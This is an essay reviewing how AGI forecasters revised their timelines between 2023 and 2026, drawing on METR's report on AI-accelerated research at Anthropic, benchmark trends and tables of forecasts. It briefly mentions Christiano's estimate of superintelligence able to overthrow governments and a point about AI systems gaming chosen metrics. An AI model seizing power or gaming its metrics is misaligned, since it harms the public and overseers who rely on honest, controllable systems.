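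Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. An AI assistant may let a researcher set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of days, but the researcher still has to wait for the training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. Under Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up research only tenfold if experiment computation stayed on its old trend. The gain would be smaller if experiments are harder to replace than the formula assumes. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and METR's results on open-ended tasks suggest that AI is still worse at judgment than at coding.

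METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This evidence is important because METR saw far more of the research process than other outsiders did. But a bottleneck can remain hidden until the work around it speeds up, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

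In Tadepalli's model, whether an explosion occurs depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Explosions occurred in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined, but published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs. This points towards the lower estimates, because the explosion in Tadepalli's model has to happen without more chips. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress could help narrow the range, but they are among the evidence the company redacted from METR's report.

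## How forecasters responded, 2023 to 2026

Within two weeks, METR's November report on Anthropic had prompted several well-known forecasters to announce earlier dates for AGI. Others had been revising their dates for years, and a few had said beforehand which signs would change their minds. We can therefore check whether those signs appeared and whether they led people to change their dates.

### An unfamiliar shooter game in an hour

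In *AI Timelines*, a written conversation from 2023, Habryka asked three forecasters how long it would be until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40.

Erdil doubted that much larger training runs would be enough to produce systems that could take over unfamiliar work. Another participant asked him to imagine that a system trained on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels was given a first-person shooter, a genre it had never seen, and played decently after about an hour of experimenting. Erdil replied that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably "update substantially" towards shorter timelines.

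This is a better test of learning speed than most benchmarks, because it specifies what the system trained on, how different the new task is and how much experience it gets. But the three forecasters disagreed about how strong a sign it would be. Cotra thought AI could speed up AI research without learning like this. She compared such a system, which could get its coding skills from enormous amounts of training, to a grizzly bear born with instincts for catching salmon. She expected less flexible AI to begin transforming the world before a system could learn anything as flexibly as people do. If such a system came early, she would move her dates towards Kokotajlo's, though he didn't think his own forecast depended on it.

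Nothing like this happened in 2025. Astra came closer in September 2026, when it needed fewer moves than the median person in ARC-AGI-3 games it hadn't seen. However, those games are much simpler than a shooter, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar ones. In late November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still listed rapid mastery of new video games as a key difference between people and current AI.

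Erdil shortened his timeline anyway. His 2023 median was in the early to mid 2060s. The title of a 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, suggests about 2055. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The sign he had named can't explain most of that change unless he gave a lot of weight to partial evidence such as Astra's games.

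Faster commercial and technical progress is a more likely cause. In Erdil's typical scenario in 2023, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and individual AI companies would earn around $30 billion a year in ten. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion by May 2026.

### How much each stage of a scenario was worth

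Kokotajlo also sketched a scenario in which AGI arrives in late 2026. The three forecasters estimated the probability of AGI by 2027 if each stage happened on schedule.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a widely used AI agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
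| Late 2025: doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: does nearly all of one company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's rise from 12% to 15% on seeing first-try success at games multiplies his odds by about 1.3, which is the likelihood ratio his answer implies. Kokotajlo's answer also gives 1.3, and Cotra's gives 1.7. For the stage in which AI doubles researchers' productivity, the ratios are 3.9 for Kokotajlo, 3.0 for Cotra and 2.4 for Erdil. All three treated faster research as stronger evidence than success at the games. The comparison is rough because each stage included other changes, and one participant assumed the games would resemble those in the training data.

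Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% in the last row implies a ratio of 44, but the jump depends on what AGI means. He explained that a system able to do all the work of an AI company would already be AGI. If the system could do only the research, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. That distinction mattered in 2026, when the new evidence was mostly about research.

### Newman's list of indicators

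In January 2025, Steve Newman published a broader list of signs in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. On his slow path, AI has changed the economy by 2035 without overturning it. On his fast path, AGI could arrive in about four years at the earliest, and outsiders should see major progress on many indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

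*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reviews the year up to July and contains much of the evidence needed to check the list.

| Newman's indicator | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman scores on very hard benchmarks | Met on FrontierMath |
| People using agents for tasks of several hours | Met in programming |
| A larger model that is better at many things at once | Met, with Claude Mythos Preview |
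| Rapidly growing spending on data centres | Met, at about $600 billion for the year |
| Success at messy tasks without clear right answers | Improving, but still weak |
| AI that adapts to a job as a new employee would | Not met |
| A fundamentally new technique each year, preferably for continuous learning | No clear example |

The indicators still missing are the ones most closely related to learning speed. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning, which would let a system keep improving from its work. He attributed the improvement in agents to more data, computation and reinforcement learning. On AA-Briefcase, a new benchmark of month-long office projects, the leading model at the time met all of a task's requirements in only about 3% of cases.

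By Newman's own standard, the evidence for the fast path is incomplete. His slow path fits the evidence even less well. In that scenario, tasks that take people more than a few hours remain especially difficult, and AI only doubles the speed at which researchers work. METR has since reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. It has also reported a doubling of Anthropic's overall progress, which would require researchers' output to far more than double.

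The fast path also included an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and programming but weak at other work, including setting research agendas. This describes late 2026 well. Newman thought AI's effect on AI research was probably the most important sign, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. METR's time inside Anthropic gave outsiders a partial view.

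### When faster progress led to a later date

Forecasters don't always expect AI milestones sooner when progress speeds up. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that the METR time horizon was growing about 50% faster than its historical rate, but he lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. He also lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

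Greenblatt had taken seriously the argument that more reinforcement learning would bring a much larger jump. He would have expected to see that jump if very short timelines were right, so its absence counted against them. The same measurement could have shortened the timeline of someone who expected progress to stall after GPT-4. Greenblatt accepted that it made continued fast progress over a longer period more likely, but he thought the missing jump mattered more.

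Greenblatt also based his forecast on a calculation that the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average for a model to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. He expected it to double every 170 days and gave the faster outcome about a 25% chance. METR's latest figure is about 110 days, much closer to 96 than to 170. At the time of the forecast, a reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible.

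Cotra, by contrast, had already shortened her timeline in early 2025, because agents were improving almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. She had expected new tests of such tasks, which she helped fund, to take two or three years to saturate, but they were on course to saturate in one to one and a half. She also thought the gains were carrying over to real use. Her new timeline was similar to Greenblatt's at the time, which was about halfway between her 2023 view of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of 4. If "halfway" means the geometric mean, that is about 7 years.

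### The AI Futures Project's three updates

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published three updates in 2026 detailing how faster progress changed its forecast dates. The first two mainly concern an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The last concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep.

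| Update | Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid 2028 |
| April 2026 | Eli Lifland | Automated coder | early 2032 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Eli Lifland | Automated coder | mid 2030 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | 2027 |

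*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the 80%-success horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that threefold reduction brings his forecast forward by about six months. More than a third of the change in his forecast may therefore have come from his impression of one model.

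By August, the group wanted a method that depended less on METR's chart, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers now work U times as fast as they would without AI, and an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of A, the simplest version of the second method is

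months until an automated coder = d × log₂((A − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

where d is the number of months that U − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speedup of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of 5 months. That requires 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current speedup, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4 in April, while METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low. The forecast is September 2027 with a starting speedup of 4 and May 2029 with 1.2. The group's three methods agreed fairly well, which made its members somewhat more confident. Their ranges were still wide, though, and Lifland's 80% range ran from 2027 to 2070.

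The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), changed the forecasts much more. It used METR's report to estimate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high below 4%. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

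Such a surprising result should change a forecast, but the size of the change depends on how reliable the measurement is. METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of only 1.3 instead of 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report like METR's has a 50% chance of appearing if AI's contribution really is 1.7 or more, and a 10% chance if it is lower. A forecaster who had put the chance of 1.7 or more at 4% should then raise it only to about 17%. A less confident starting forecast would give a much higher result, and the group did suspect that its model was wrong.

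METR's figure had the most influence on the new forecast, which also drew on two trends at Anthropic. Extrapolating the share of the company's research tasks that AI had automated gave a date of late 2027, and extrapolating its staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid 2028. Both trends come from the same company, though, and its staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

### What changed Patel's and Christiano's minds

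Patel had been one of the best-known sceptics of very short timelines. Notes for the Limitless Podcast give Patel's earlier estimate as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel named the lack of continual learning as the main reason companies struggled to get humanlike work from language models.

In November 2026, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel's evidence included METR's report and companies' own figures on AI use. For instance, by August Anthropic classified Claude as leading over 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

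Progress in mathematics also had a large influence on forecasters. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from school competitions. Two years later, AI was settling questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, including a Millennium Prize problem that took it 88 hours. Patel argues that this kind of ability suits AI research even better than mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI developers mainly want methods that measurably improve a model, even if no one understands why. A system that keeps trying and combining known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress in AI research.

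Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. That is a good answer for mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI research can do without such judgment. Cindy Wu points out that improving a metric first requires choosing one that a system can't game, and sees this choice as most of the work of building AGI. Patel's examples of suitable metrics include how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters a new video game.

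Patel still says that current models learn poorly and that this limits their productivity. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. But he has concluded that companies can automate AI research before fixing this weakness, and that the automated researchers will then fix it. Kokotajlo likewise expects AI's inefficient use of data to "melt away" once research accelerates. If they are right, humanlike learning speed will appear late, after AI research has accelerated, and anyone waiting for it as an early sign will get little warning.

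Paul Christiano's forecast changed at least as much. In 2023, Cotra thought his timeline was perhaps slightly longer than hers, which suggests a median in the late 2030s for automating remote jobs. In November 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano had joined OpenAI's board by then but was speaking as a private citizen. Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

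Christiano's reasoning is about AI taking over AI research. It is consistent with his 2021 argument that progress would be fairly smooth, since smooth growth can still be very fast.

These revisions are not independent of one another. Häggström was already shortening his timeline, and Christiano's interview led him to shorten it further. Cotra wrote in 2025 that she deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. Kokotajlo's estimate of the programming speedup also partly reflected Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions. If METR overestimated the acceleration, that mistake would affect many of the new forecasts.

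Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the updates but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought the timing was odd, telling forecasters, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their internal progress. A reasonable forecaster could still have waited for METR, because the companies have an interest in how people see their progress and outsiders had little way to check.

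### Why others moved less

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does. Much of their disagreement is about a software-only singularity, a fast version of the software-driven explosion that Tadepalli modelled. The explosion would have to last long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

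Erdil still expects rapid progress of other kinds. He thinks that in 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Beating any game would be the sign he named in 2023 if the AI needed only an hour to learn each one, but it might train on each for a very long time first.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which would slow progress. A system that books travel, for example, has to encounter the problems that arise in real bookings. Companies can't speed up that experience by adding chips, as DeepMind did with games of Go. Cotra asked whether better transfer learning could avoid this, by letting systems apply what they learn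 where data are plentiful to jobs where data are scarce. Narayanan's speed limit would weaken if systems could learn more from a few real cases.

Sayash Kapoor, who often writes with Narayanan, was not surprised when METR found in November that models did badly at designing useful AI evaluations. He and Narayanan expect models to do better at tasks that a computer can check than at work that requires judgment. The results in mathematics are therefore weaker evidence against their view than a comparable advance in management or legal advice would be.

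Wiblin describes two businesses that show the gap. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had one AI system run a shop in San Francisco and another run a café in Stockholm. The AI running the café hired two baristas and arranged electricity, but also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence. But the systems did worst at long-term planning, where feedback is slow.

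Wiblin also questions how much AI progress would speed up if research became faster. One AI researcher told him that some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago now takes an afternoon, partly because of shared software. Researchers had become hundreds of times faster at those tasks, but progress in the field had stayed roughly constant because the remaining problems were harder. This anecdote covers only a few tasks, and a system that automated all of a researcher's work might have a different effect.

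He was less successful with Mythos. In July, he thought its jump in capability probably came from its unusual size rather than a permanently faster pace, because Anthropic's next model seemed to return to the old rate. He expected similar jumps every year or two, whenever a company trained a model larger than any before it, but warned that two data points were too few to be sure. METR later analyzed data that included unreleased models and found a more lasting increase in the pace.

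### Who had discounted the speedup

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve after early 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions over 18 months. Some came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events).

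| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
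| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's and still far too low. (His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.)

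Todd attributes his early errors partly to discounting the faster trend that began in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether that pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. For METR's time horizon, this method would have given a March 2025 forecast of about 15 hours for November 2026, taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but METR measured 27 hours.

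Splitting the difference was a sensible response to a short trend, and similar caution had been right about Atari, but it failed here because the faster pace continued. Todd also mistakenly thought of a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points, rather than as a doubling that would next take the score to 8% on a steady exponential. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

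Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores did not necessarily predict AGI too late. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who thinks the main obstacle to AGI is learning in messy workplaces could be right about that even if they underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

The errors matter more for people who derived their AGI dates from the same trends. Kokotajlo and Lifland used METR's time horizon to forecast an automated coder, so faster growth in the horizon directly shortened their timelines. Erdil's 2023 forecast depended less directly on these trends. He gave a 50% chance that models based mainly on computation captured most of what mattered, and said that if he fully trusted them, he would roughly agree with Cotra's 13 years. Rapid gains on benchmarks gave him a reason to trust those models more,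 but AI systems could still lack other abilities, which was the concern behind his longer estimate.
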